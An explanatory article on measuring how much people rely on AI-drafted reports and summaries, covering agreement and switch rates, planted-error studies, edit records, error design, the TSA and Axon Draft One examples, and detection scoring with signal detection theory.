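# Measuring reliance on AI drafts and summaries with planted errors and edit records

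## Why counting agreement does not work for drafts and summaries

Reliance on AI is how much a person's finished work depends on what an AI system supplied. Researchers first studied it with systems that gave one answer at a time, such as a diagnosis or a prediction. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also draft whole documents, which a doctor, lawyer or intelligence analyst then reviews and signs. Reliance on these drafts is harder to measure because the person never simply accepts or rejects them.

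Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. The two are related, but Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025) that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. Reliance can fail in two ways. Over-reliance means keeping or acting on AI content that is wrong, as when a programmer accepts suggested code that contains a security hole. Under-reliance means rejecting or needlessly changing AI content that is right, so the person loses useful help.

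Automation bias is one common explanation for over-reliance. In a discussion of hiring software, *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes Mosier and colleagues, who describe it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads people to make commission errors, where they follow a wrong instruction from the system, and omission errors, where they miss a problem because the system raised no alarm.

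The effect can be large even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestions were correct, but only 19.8% when they were wrong. Among very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% with correct suggestions to 45.5% with wrong ones. Fluent, confident prose might make the bias worse, though none of the studies in the review tested that directly.

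### The agreement rate and the switch rate

Each mammogram came with one suggestion, so the researchers could simply check whether the radiologist's rating matched it. Most measures of reliance start from a check of this kind. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give the two standard formulas:

$$\text{agreement rate} = \frac{\text{final decisions that match the AI's advice}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

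$$\text{switch rate} = \frac{\text{decisions the person switched to match the advice}}{\text{decisions where the person's first answer differed from the advice}}$$

Measuring the switch rate requires a first answer, so in the usual two-step experiment the participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found this kind of design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

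The extra step matters because two people can have the same agreement rate even when the AI influenced one far more than the other. Suppose each answers ten questions and ends up matching the AI on seven, an agreement rate of 70%. The first initially matched the AI on six questions and switched to its answer on one of the remaining four, a switch rate of 25%. The second initially matched it on only two and switched on five of the remaining eight, a switch rate of 62.5%.

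Neither rate shows whether the advice was good. To separate over-reliance from under-reliance, researchers have to sort the cases by whether the AI was right. *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) did this with agreement. Its participants judged, for example, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and they saw a statistical model's prediction from the start. The paper measured over-reliance as the share of the model's wrong predictions that a participant agreed with, and under-reliance as the share of its right predictions that the participant disagreed with. Because participants didn't first answer alone, someone who would have made the same mistake unaided still counts as over-reliant.

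Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured switches to good advice and switches to bad advice separately. They gave 400 people logic questions from the American law-school admission test, took a first answer, showed advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o that was right about half the time, and took a second answer. They then dropped every case in which the first answer already agreed with the advice. In the remaining cases, participants who saw the advice without a warning followed good advice 66% of the time and bad advice 56% of the time. A single switch rate would not have shown that they barely distinguished the two.

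For questions with one answer, then, the method works well, provided that the researcher records the first answer and knows the right one.

### What goes wrong with a text

In an invented example, an LLM drafts a situation report (a short account of current events for decision-makers) from a file of source documents. The draft contains 20 claims, each a single statement that someone can check against the sources. Researchers have deliberately made 4 of these claims false (the planted errors), and the other 16 are true. Reviewer A edits 10% of the text, corrects 2 of the planted errors and makes 1 true claim false. Reviewer B rewrites 40% of the text for style but leaves the factual content of all 20 claims unchanged.

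| Invented example | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of text changed | 10% | 40% |
| Planted errors corrected, out of 4 | 2 | 0 |
| True claims spoiled, out of 16 | 1 | 0 |
| False claims in the finished report | 3 | 4 |

Calculating an agreement rate requires a list of decisions, which a draft does not provide. If the whole report counts as one decision, both reviewers accepted it with changes, which is neither agreement nor disagreement. If each claim counts as a decision, A kept the meaning of 17 out of 20, an agreement rate of 85%, and B kept the meaning of all 20, a rate of 100%. By amount of text, A kept 90% and B kept 60%. B therefore relied on the AI more than A did when measured by claims, but much less when measured by text, and the researcher chooses the measure before looking at any data. Ibrahim and colleagues call this the "unit of reliance" problem and point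 out that people may take over single words, whole sentences or only the general direction of an LLM's answer, and reject the rest.

The switch rate fares worse. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance formally as

$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}]$$

where $y^{AI}$ is the AI's recommendation, $y^{H}$ is the person's own, and $a$ is the one the person finally chooses. In words, $\gamma$ is the probability of going with the AI given that the two differ. When they coincide, the definition does not apply. In the invented example there is no $y^{H}$ at all. Neither reviewer had written a report, or held a view on most of the 20 claims, before the draft appeared. Both the top and the bottom of the fraction are zero.

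Making the reviewers write their own reports first would use up the time the draft was meant to save and change the behaviour under study. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that answering first is itself a way to make people think harder, and that many users will skip that step as LLM use spreads. Two independently written reports would also differ in what they cover, so many claims in one would have no counterpart in the other to "switch" from.

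Then there is partial acceptance. A reviewer who reads that officials "confirmed" a troop movement may keep the movement and change the verb to "reported". Whether that counts as accepting the claim is a matter of judgement. Even a single number raises the difficulty. In a second task, Bo and colleagues asked people to guess how many beans were in a jar, and measured how far each guess moved towards the AI's figure:

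$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final guess} - \text{first guess}}{\text{AI's figure} - \text{first guess}}$$

A person who changes their guess from 400 to 600 after seeing advice of 800 has moved halfway and scores 0.5. If any real movement towards the advice counts as reliance, people relied on it in 79.7% of trials. The same guesses give a rate of 60.7% if people must move more than halfway, and 32.7% if they must adopt the advice almost completely. Reliance is harder to measure in sentences because there is no scale for how far the writer moved.

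One way around this problem is to split the text into pieces that people must accept or reject. For *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students eight AI suggestions for revising a proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. Students who only had to choose accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions and 81% of the sound ones. Students who also had to justify each choice in writing accepted 41% and 86%. The overall acceptance rates, about 73% and 64%, differ only modestly. Scoring each suggestion against its known quality is clearly better, because it shows the 24-point fall in acceptance of flawed suggestions.

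But Tao and colleagues could record a decision on every suggestion because the students had to make one. The sentences of a draft are already on the page and stay there unless the reviewer changes them. When a reviewer leaves a sentence alone, the finished text looks the same whether they checked it against the source or never read it.

Counting agreement works worst when the draft omits an important fact. Suppose the source file says that the only bridge into a town has closed, and the draft leaves this out. A reviewer can check each claim in the draft, agree with all of them for good reason, and still send out a misleading report. The closure is not among the draft's 20 claims, so the agreement rate doesn't count it. Omission errors, in the automation-bias sense, are also most likely here, because nothing in the draft prompts the reviewer to check whether the bridge is open.

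### Why trust questionnaires cannot fill the gap

When a person rates their trust in the system at 5 out of 7, the rating covers the whole system and cannot show which of the 4 false claims they let through. Trust ratings also do not reliably match behaviour.

The most direct evidence comes from *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), in which 26 NASA researchers edited LLM-written texts of about 300 words, once with ordinary links to sources and once with a tool that marked which claims the sources supported and what the LLM had left out. The tool lowered average trust in the LLM from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but did not detectably change how much of the draft people kept. On a scale where 1 means no edits, the averages were 0.73 with ordinary links and 0.75 with the tool. One participant did not believe that everything the AI said was accurate, but "figured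 it was close enough to complete the task at hand".

That study is small, and more than half the participants complained about the time limit of roughly twenty minutes, so it could have missed a modest effect on editing. Still, it shows that a fall in trust scores is not evidence that people have started to make more corrections.

Other papers also report that how much people rely on AI can differ from how much they trust it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI because it invented facts and was weak at mathematics, but they still relied on it heavily. They made little use of human experts, partly because they feared looking incompetent. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty affect how much people rely on AI but not how much they trust it. Questionnaires are still useful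 for learning why people behave as they do, but the behaviour has to be measured separately.

### Planted errors, edit records and propagation

Researchers have used three measures that do not need a single recommendation or a first answer. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used all three in one experiment with 77 people, reported in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*.

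A planted error is a false statement or omission that a researcher deliberately puts into an AI text. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, participants summarised a 700-word science article with the help of an LLM whose instructions contained 11 errors. For instance, the article explained that sneezing flushes out particulates, and the LLM changed this to cells. Because the researchers know what is wrong and where, they can count the errors each reviewer notices and corrects. They can also count false alarms, which are correct claims that a reviewer flags or changes as if they were wrong. Planted errors also partly make up for the missing first answer, because they help show what came from the AI. Few people who had read the article would come up with "cells" themselves, so if the word appears in a summary, it very probably came from the AI. On this measure, Reviewer A, who corrected two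 errors, did better than Reviewer B, who corrected none, though A also had one false alarm.

An edit record contains the draft, the final text and, if the software stores them, the changes made in between. Researchers often reduce it to an edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. A record that includes each change also shows how the person worked. Liu and colleagues logged copying, pasting, typing and deleting in a trip-planning task. Participants who kept more errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept fewer did so one to three times a minute and sometimes revised what they had pasted. Edit records suit everyday work because nobody has to plant errors in the draft. However, the amount of editing doesn't show whether someone caught the errors, since Reviewer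 B changed four times as much text as Reviewer A and left every error in place.

The propagation rate is the share of errors in the AI draft that remain in the finished product. Liu and colleagues used it to score over-reliance for the summary and the trip plan, dividing the number of planted errors left in each person's finished work by the number planted. The same calculation works for natural errors, which the model makes by itself, if someone first checks the draft against its sources. This rate comes closest to measuring what matters to the reader of a situation report, who never sees the edits. Reviewer A leaves two of the four planted errors in the report, and Reviewer B leaves all four. Reviewer A also introduced an error into a true claim, which needs a separate count because it was never in the draft.

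## How errors are planted in a draft

Software engineers planted errors long before anyone did so in AI text. In the early 1970s Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed adding known bugs to a program before testing it. The share that the testers found would help to estimate how many of the program's own bugs they had missed. If engineers plant $S$ bugs, and testers find $s$ of those along with $n$ of the program's own, the estimated number of original bugs is

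$$\hat{N} = n \times \frac{S}{s}$$

If testers find 10 of 20 planted bugs, they estimate that they have also found half of the original bugs. If they have found 15 original bugs, the estimated total is 30, and about 15 are still in the program. This works only if the planted bugs are as hard to find as the original ones. Tests that plant errors in text rely on the same assumption, and most of the work of building one goes into making that assumption roughly true.

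Medical journals later tested their reviewers this way. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues put eight weaknesses into a paper that the *BMJ* had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a review noticed two of the eight on average. Someone reviewing an AI draft has an advantage over those reviewers, because they can usually check each claim against the source documents.

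### Preparing a clean draft

The invented situation report from earlier contains 20 claims drawn from a file of source documents. The file must be short enough for a participant to check every claim in the time allowed. Otherwise, participants may miss an error only because they ran out of time.

The contents should also be new to the participants. An analyst who worked on the same town last month may spot a false casualty figure from memory, without opening the file. Alharbi (2026) had the same problem in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, where the reviewers were AI models, and solved it by using papers submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, which were too recent to be in the models' training data.

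Researchers then generate the draft, ideally with the model and instructions that participants would use at work. They have to remove the draft's natural errors before planting any. If they miss one and a careful participant corrects it, the error won't be in the answer key, so they will mark the participant down for a false alarm.

Two people should do this check separately, claim by claim, because many natural errors are matters of interpretation. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and NotebookLM questions about 300 documents on the proposed American ban of TikTok. The tools often added descriptions that the documents did not support, for example that an article was "written for a general audience". One checker might call that false and another harmless padding. A single author did all the coding in that study, so it could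 not measure how often two checkers would disagree.

The checkers should correct the facts and leave the style alone. If an editor polishes the draft, it stops reading like the model's own work, and any sentence that someone alters later may stand out.

### Five kinds of error

The table shows five common kinds of planted error, with invented examples from the situation report.

| Kind of error | True version | Planted version |
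|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | About 40 trucks crossed the border. | About 60 trucks crossed the border. |
| Reversed relation | The army withdrew after the militia advanced. | The militia advanced after the army withdrew. |
| Wrong attribution | An opposition party called the vote unfair. | The election commission called the vote unfair. |
| Overstated certainty | The fire may have been deliberate. | The fire was deliberate. |
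| Invented source | Two drivers described the road as unsafe. | Two drivers and a UN road survey described the road as unsafe. (No such survey exists.) |

Some of the errors Alharbi planted in research papers changed the reported results. One changed a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times. Another reversed a finding that accuracy improved with a model's depth, so that it got worse instead. A third changed a claim that a method performed "comparably" to earlier ones into a claim that it beat them all.

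Some kinds of error take more work to catch than others. A reviewer can check the number of trucks by finding one line in the file. The reviewer has to look through the whole file to be sure that the UN survey does not exist, because no line contradicts the claim. When the error is overstated certainty, the reviewer may find the right passage, see that it is about a deliberate fire, and move on without noticing that the draft left out the word "may".

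The mix of error kinds therefore affects the detection rate. Alharbi's reviewers were two AI models, not people. With ordinary reviewing instructions and text without figures, one model caught 67% of the invalid statistical claims, but neither caught any reversed trends. That model would have looked like a good reviewer in a study made up mostly of invalid statistical claims, and useless in one made up of reversed trends.

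### Matching the errors that models make

The best guide to the right mix of planted errors is the mix of errors models make on their own. Hagar and colleagues found at least one hallucination, their term for an unsupported statement, in 12 of 40 answers. Few of these involved invented names or wrong numbers. More often the tools overstated what a document showed or dropped the attribution, for example by presenting a senator's opinion about TikTok as fact. Several answers also contained invented quotations. On this evidence, a test that planted only wrong numbers would measure how well people catch a fairly rare kind of error.

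Medicine has better figures for how often errors occur. Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, interviewed eight psychiatrists who had tried an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. They cite an evaluation of LLM-written clinical notes in which clinicians annotated nearly 13,000 sentences and found a hallucination rate of about 1.5% and an omission rate of 3.5%. They also cite a commentary that puts the overall error rate of modern scribes at roughly 1% to 3%. One of the psychiatrists had seen a note that recorded a patient's mood as euphoric when it was not.

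An error in 30% of answers sounds far worse than an error in 1.5% of sentences, but the two figures count different things. If each sentence has a 1.5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that a 20-sentence text contains at least one error is

$$1 - 0.985^{20} \approx 26\%$$

Hagar and colleagues found that errors cluster, with Gemini's faulty answers containing about four each. A realistic set of drafts would therefore include many with no errors and a few with several, instead of having one error in every draft.

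These figures go out of date quickly. Hagar and colleagues tested products from July and August 2025 on a single topic, and the clinical rates come from particular systems and kinds of note. Someone planning a study now should run the current model on the study's own documents, count each kind of error, and plant errors in similar proportions. The count should include omissions, which outnumber hallucinations in the clinical evaluation. Planting omissions takes a different method because there is no false sentence for anyone to find.

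### How many errors to plant

Planted errors can fairly easily match real ones in kind, but matching their rate is much harder. The invented situation report has 4 false claims out of 20, or 20%. If each claim is one sentence, that is about 13 times the clinical hallucination rate of 1.5%. At the clinical rate, a participant would have to read about 13 such reports to meet four errors.

Researchers plant more errors because they need something to count, but the error rate itself changes how people read. The best-known evidence comes from a 2005 study of visual search, in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner, and they want stronger evidence before they report a find.

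Checking a claim against a file is slower and more deliberate than scanning a picture, so the size of the effect may well differ for text, but the direction is probably the same. A reviewer whose last thirty drafts were clean has little reason to open the source file for the next one. Similarly, a psychiatrist in Bokhari and colleagues' study said it was good that the scribe was not fully accurate, because people would rely on it too much after ten or twenty good sessions. That is one person's opinion, but it is consistent with the picture experiments.

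Planting too many errors can raise the detection rate for reasons that would not exist at work. A participant who finds two obvious mistakes in the first paragraph may guess that the researchers put them there and start looking for more, or may decide that this particular AI is bad and check everything it wrote. Telling participants to check can have a similar effect. When Alharbi added an instruction to cross-check the papers, the AI reviewers' detection rate rose from 12.1% to 22.2%. People may react more or less strongly than that, but a study that opens with "please look carefully for errors" does not measure ordinary reliance.

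The detection rate from a draft with many planted errors probably overestimates the rate in everyday work. Researchers can reduce this problem by using more drafts and leaving most of them clean. If 100 participants each read ten short reports with three planted errors among them, the study still collects 300 chances to catch an error, at an average of 0.3 errors per report. This takes longer and costs more, so a cheaper option is to give one group many errors and another group few, and compare their detection rates. Researchers should also separately analyze the first planted error each person encounters, since no earlier one has put that person on guard.

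### Severity, placement and controls

Errors planted at random vary in importance. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a test for AI systems that review research papers. They first had an LLM contradict randomly chosen sentences, which were sometimes claims in the abstract and sometimes minor technical details. They then had a second model map each paper as a network of claims, evidence and methods, and graded each error by its distance from a main claim. Their own reviewing system caught 73% of the contradictions of main claims, but only 21% of those four steps away in the network.

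Teo and colleagues take this fall as a sign that their scale works. It could also have a simpler cause, which is that authors repeat their main claims, so a reviewer has several chances to notice that one has changed. For a situation report, a more direct way to grade severity is to ask experienced readers whether the error would change what a decision-maker does. By that test, a wrong date for a ceasefire would be more severe than a wrong date for a routine meeting, which might not affect any decision.

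Placement also matters when a draft repeats a fact. For example, a draft might give the number of displaced people in its opening line and again near the end. If the researcher changes only one figure, an attentive reader can see the conflict without opening the source file. If the researcher changes both, the error tests whether the reader checks the source. Both skills are fair to measure, but they are separate, so the answer key should record which one each error needs. The researcher should also spread errors through the text, because people may read the last paragraph less carefully than the first.

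The true claims in a draft need as much planning as the planted errors, because they show whether a reader distinguishes between the two. If a draft has 16 true claims and 4 false ones, a reader who flags all 20 catches every error but also wrongly flags every true claim. The true claims should resemble the errors. If one error is a wrong number, the draft should also contain correct numbers that look equally surprising.

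The closest control for a false claim is the same claim in its true form. Researchers can prepare two versions of the report, each with four errors, and put the errors in different places in the two versions. Half the participants read that 60 trucks crossed the border, and the other half read the correct figure of 40. If 50% of the first group and 20% of the second flag the sentence, much of the flagging in the first group was not a response to the error.

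When participants work under more than one condition, the order of the conditions needs to vary too. In Bokhari and colleagues' study, every psychiatrist typed notes in the first consultations and used the AI scribe in the later ones. The study therefore cannot show whether any improvement came from the scribe, from practice, or from knowing the scenarios better. If half the psychiatrists had used the scribe first, the effects of practice would have roughly cancelled out. Planted errors are another reason to vary the order, since anyone who catches an error in the first draft will probably read the second more warily.

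### Checking that the errors are fair

Before anyone takes part, people who know the subject should agree that each planted error is false according to the source and that a careful reader could find it. Otherwise, a low detection rate could simply mean that some of the errors were impossible to find. Alharbi had an LLM propose the changes, screened them automatically, and then had them reviewed to make sure they were detectable. This process left the contradicting evidence in each paper and produced 145 errors in 55 papers.

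The experts also have to judge whether an error reads naturally. LLMs can write large numbers of false sentences quickly, but many of these sentences fit badly into the surrounding text. Teo and colleagues had human raters look at 50 of the contradictions that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had written for their test. The raters judged that 34% did not flow from one sentence to the next, but that only 8% sounded obviously AI-written.

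A planted error that changes one fact and leaves the rest of the sentence alone avoids two problems found in some published examples. In one example, a paper described its method as simple, training-free and the first of its kind. The altered version said the method needed extensive training and offered nothing new, which no author would write. Another alteration changed six technical details in one short passage, so a reviewer had six chances to notice something wrong.

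Awkward errors push the detection rate up, because a reader can stumble over the sentence without checking any facts. A rough calculation gives the possible size of the effect. Suppose that reviewers catch all of the incoherent 34% by their awkwardness, and catch the remaining 66% at some lower rate $d$. The measured detection rate is then

$$D = 0.34 + 0.66\,d$$

A measured rate of 50% would mean that reviewers caught only about 24% of the errors that read smoothly. This is an extreme case, since readers often overlook clumsy sentences, but it shows how far the measured rate could mislead. The correction rate can mislead in the same way, because a reviewer who deletes a sentence for reading badly also removes the error without knowing that the sentence was false.

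Teo and colleagues' results show some sign of this effect. Their system caught about 41% of the machine-made contradictions but only 26% of the genuine errors in withdrawn papers, even under the more lenient scoring. However, the withdrawn papers came mostly from mathematics and physics, while the system was built for machine-learning papers, so awkward wording can explain only part of the gap.

The audit was small and covered only altered passages, so it doesn't show how many untouched passages the same raters would have called incoherent. In technical papers, there may be some. A better check is to mix altered and unaltered sentences, hide where each came from, and ask raters which ones look wrong. If they pick an altered sentence more often than its true counterpart, the altered sentence needs rewriting. In an AI draft, sounding AI-written doesn't reveal which sentences were altered, because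 they all sound that way.

### Fixing the text and debriefing

Once the errors have passed these checks, the researchers freeze the draft and the answer key, so every participant assigned to a version sees the same words. If 70 people out of 100 miss the reversed order of the army's withdrawal, all 70 missed it in the same sentence. Liu and colleagues instead put errors in a chatbot's instructions and let people talk to it. This is closer to the way many people use these tools, but the errors and their wording can vary between conversations, which makes participants harder to compare.

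To freeze the text, researchers also have to disable any button that regenerates it and decide in advance whether participants may check the draft with another AI tool. If only some participants paste the file into a chatbot, differences in their results will partly reflect what the chatbots caught.

Telling participants about the planted errors beforehand would change how they read. Researchers can still truthfully say that the draft comes from an AI and may contain mistakes, which is also what participants would hear at work. Researchers owe participants a full explanation afterwards, but they should first ask whether participants suspected anything, because the answer is useless once the errors have been revealed. They can then analyse those who were suspicious separately.

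A good debriefing goes through each false claim and gives the correct version. Telling participants only that some of the text was false is not enough, because psychologists have found that people often keep relying on a false claim after learning that it was wrong, and a correct replacement helps them stop. This matters most when the material is about real subjects. A doctor who has just read a false dose, or an analyst who has read a false claim about a real armed group, may otherwise use it at work.

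### Planting errors in live work

Some organisations plant false items in real work, where nobody can debrief the public if one gets through. The oldest large example is airport security. *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (Route Fifty, 2000) described Threat Image Projection, a new Federal Aviation Administration system that would show screeners random fictional images of guns and other threats. According to *Airport Passenger Screening*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which later took over airport screening, was not using the system in 2003 but planned to activate it fully.

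The system was in regular use by 2016. GAO's *Aviation Security* explains that it displays fictional guns or explosives on X-ray images of real passengers' bags, which officers are expected to identify. Managers must review the results every month, and officers who score below a secret target percentage must take remedial training. One stated purpose is to keep officers sharp at identifying items they do not routinely see. TSA's *Threat Image Projection* adds that the tests keep officers "focused and attentive" and help the agency shape its training.

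GAO found that airports using the system were not sending complete results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. A missed image is harmless in itself because the gun exists only on the screen and the bag is unchanged, so designers can make the images as realistic as they like.

A planted sentence has no such separation, because the text on the screen is also the product. Axon, an American company that makes body cameras and Tasers, faces this problem with Draft One, which uses an LLM to turn body-camera audio into a draft police report. In OFFICER Magazine's *Reporting Live* (2024), the product's manager described a feature that can "sprinkle in obvious errors" for the officer to remove. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) confirms that this optional setting exists. When a police department turns it on, the software adds absurd sentences to the draft after the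 officer has previewed it. In one of the guide's examples, an international spy network turns out to be a group of trained squirrels. The officer must remove these sentences before copying the draft or submitting the report.

*Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that most agencies would not use the option to plant errors in drafts. Westword reported that two Colorado police departments, Arvada and Westminster, had switched it off, while Frederick and Wheat Ridge used it.

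Finding the squirrels is no evidence that an officer would catch the natural errors that matter in a police report, such as a misheard "yeah" that turns into a confession. The officer can spot the squirrels by skimming, without comparing any claim with the recording. An officer who knows that the draft contains a silly sentence may also look for it and stop once it is gone.

Draft One's check also doesn't produce a detection rate, unlike the airport system, which records each miss. Every officer who submits a report has removed every planted sentence, because the software requires it. The number who first tried to submit the report with planted sentences still in it would be useful, but the log entries that Axon lists in the guide don't include failed attempts. Departments that keep the original AI draft, as some new laws require, won't find the planted sentences there either, because the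 software adds them after saving that version.

More realistic errors would make the test far more informative but also far more dangerous. Stanley points out that a police report is often the only official account of an incident. Later readers could not distinguish a planted "60 trucks" in a situation report, or a planted threat in an arrest report, from a fact. The officer would also have signed a statement that the arrest report was accurate.

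A software block reduces this risk without removing it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found that at least three times a bug had let officers get around Draft One's safeguards against submitting unread reports. The group doesn't say whether the planted sentences were among those safeguards. Subtle errors would be harder to block. If a reviewer rewrites the sentence about the trucks but keeps the false number, software that searches for the original wording will miss it and let the report through. A colleague might also copy the false number from a shared draft before the reviewer has finished.

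Even a good system for removing planted errors would miss some if enough people used it. Suppose an agency plants one realistic error in each of 10,000 reports, reviewers correct 80% of them, and the software catches 99% of the rest. Twenty reports would still go out with a falsehood that the agency itself had written. That is hard to justify for documents that can send someone to prison or start a military operation, particularly when a safer test is available. The agency can put realistic errors into copies of old drafts, mix those copies into a reviewer's normal queue, and make sure the system never releases them. This takes some of the reviewer's time but keeps planted errors out of real reports.

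## How detection is scored

Researchers score a reviewer's returned draft by comparing it with the answer key and counting how many planted errors the reviewer caught. "Caught" can mean that the reviewer noticed an error, flagged it, corrected it, or removed it by chance while rewriting. Studies often count all four together, although each needs different evidence. In the invented example below, a fire was deliberate according to the draft, but only possibly deliberate according to the source file.

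| Event | What the reviewer does | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Suspects that the sentence is wrong | The reviewer's own account, given during the reading or straight after it |
| Flagging | Marks the sentence | The mark, and a reason that names the fault |
| Correcting | Changes "was" to "may have been" | The final text, compared with the source |
| Removing by chance | Cuts the paragraph to save space | The deletion, and a sign that the reviewer would have cut a true sentence too |

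Noticing is the hardest step to observe because it leaves no mark on the page. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates detecting a cue from interpreting it, and points out that interpretation depends partly on the downsides people expect from intervening. A reviewer may doubt the word "deliberate", decide it isn't worth bothering a colleague about, and move on. Researchers could ask reviewers to think aloud, but that would probably make them read more carefully than usual. Most studies therefore estimate the detection rate from flags or corrections, and miss any doubts that people kept to themselves.

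A mark without a reason is weak evidence that a reader noticed an error, since someone who underlines half the page will hit many of the errors by chance. Fan and Chang (2026), in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, gave 639 students an AI-written report of about 1,200 words with 12 planted errors. They counted a mark only if the student's reason identified the planted error. One assistant scored each response against a fixed key, so the study doesn't show how often a second scorer would have disagreed.

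People also flag errors without correcting them, or correct them badly. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* reports detection and correction separately for AI checkers. One model, DeepSeek-R1, detected 89% of the errors in the main test set and corrected 95% of the errors it flagged. If both figures apply to the same reports, it corrected about 85% of all the errors, well below what a reader would assume from the 95% alone.

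What counts as a correction depends on whether people start from their own answer or the AI's. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos alone, then saw an AI system's ratings, some of which the researchers had replaced with wrong ones. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted ratings and 10% of the correct ones, yet they revised their own ratings almost as often after seeing a correct AI rating (17%) as after seeing a planted one (21%). Each expert already had a rating, and keeping it was often the right response to a bad suggestion, so the 21% does not mean that they failed to correct the errors they had spotted. A reviewer of a draft starts from the AI's text, so leaving it unchanged keeps the error.

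Researchers can estimate chance removals with the two-version design from the previous section by comparing how many people delete the false sentence with how many delete its true counterpart. Deleting the false sentence keeps its claim out of the finished report, whatever the reason for the deletion.

### Looking for errors and reading normally

Asking people to flag errors changes how they read. In *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, readers found about 10 percentage points fewer misspellings when told to read for understanding than when told to look for errors. Instructions could matter more for factual errors, because a misspelling is visible on the page but a reviewer may have to open the source file to find a false claim.

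Fan and Chang's students caught 53.9% of the planted errors on average, but their task was to mark problems, so the figure probably overstates what they would catch in ordinary reading. Dong and colleagues similarly warned their experts to verify the AI's ratings instead of copying them.

A study can measure both whether people correct errors unprompted and whether they can find them when asked. Participants first prepare the report for release, with no mention of planted errors, and researchers score their corrections. After submitting it, participants get a fresh copy of the draft and mark everything they think is wrong. If someone corrects one of four errors in the first stage and flags three in the second, they were able to find most of the errors but either did not look for them at first or did not think them worth fixing. The second reading also gives people another chance to notice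 errors, so some improvement would occur even if the instructions had no effect.

### Detection, correction and false-alarm rates

Three rates summarise the counts:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{planted errors noticed}}{\text{all planted errors}}$$

$$\text{correction rate} = \frac{\text{planted errors put right}}{\text{all planted errors}}$$

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{true claims flagged or changed as if wrong}}{\text{all true claims}}$$

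In the running example, Reviewer A corrected 2 of the 4 planted errors and wrongly changed 1 of the 16 true claims, for a correction rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 6.25%. Reviewer B scores zero on both. B rewrote 40% of the text, but style edits that keep the meaning don't count as false alarms.

Some studies count only the errors caught. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Litvak did not measure false positives, so a tendency to report more problems overall could explain some of the best system's lead.

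False alarms matter even more when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer with A's two rates checks 1,000 claims, of which 15 are false. That is 1.5%, the rate of hallucinated sentences in the clinical notes discussed earlier. The reviewer would correct 7 or 8 of the 15 errors but spoil about 62 of the 985 true claims, leaving the text much worse. Real reviewers would probably change fewer claims in such a clean text, but a false-alarm rate that looks small in a test can still be a serious problem at work.

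A single accuracy score hides all this. A treated 17 of the 20 claims correctly, or 85%, and B treated 16 correctly, or 80%. B caught none of the errors, and would have scored 98.5% on the clinical text by the same method.

### Sensitivity and the threshold for flagging

Signal detection theory separately measures how well people distinguish false claims from true ones and how readily they flag claims. It assumes each claim raises some level of suspicion in the reviewer. False claims raise more suspicion on average, but some true claims look more suspicious than some false ones. The reviewer flags every claim that raises their suspicion above a personal threshold.

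Sensitivity, written $d'$ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion for false claims and the average for true ones, in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe how to calculate such measures from two rates:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

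$H$ is the hit rate, here the share of planted errors caught, and $F$ is the false-alarm rate. $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution and turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A $d'$ of 0 means that the reviewer flags false and true claims equally often. $c$ is positive when the reviewer is reluctant to flag and negative when the reviewer flags readily.

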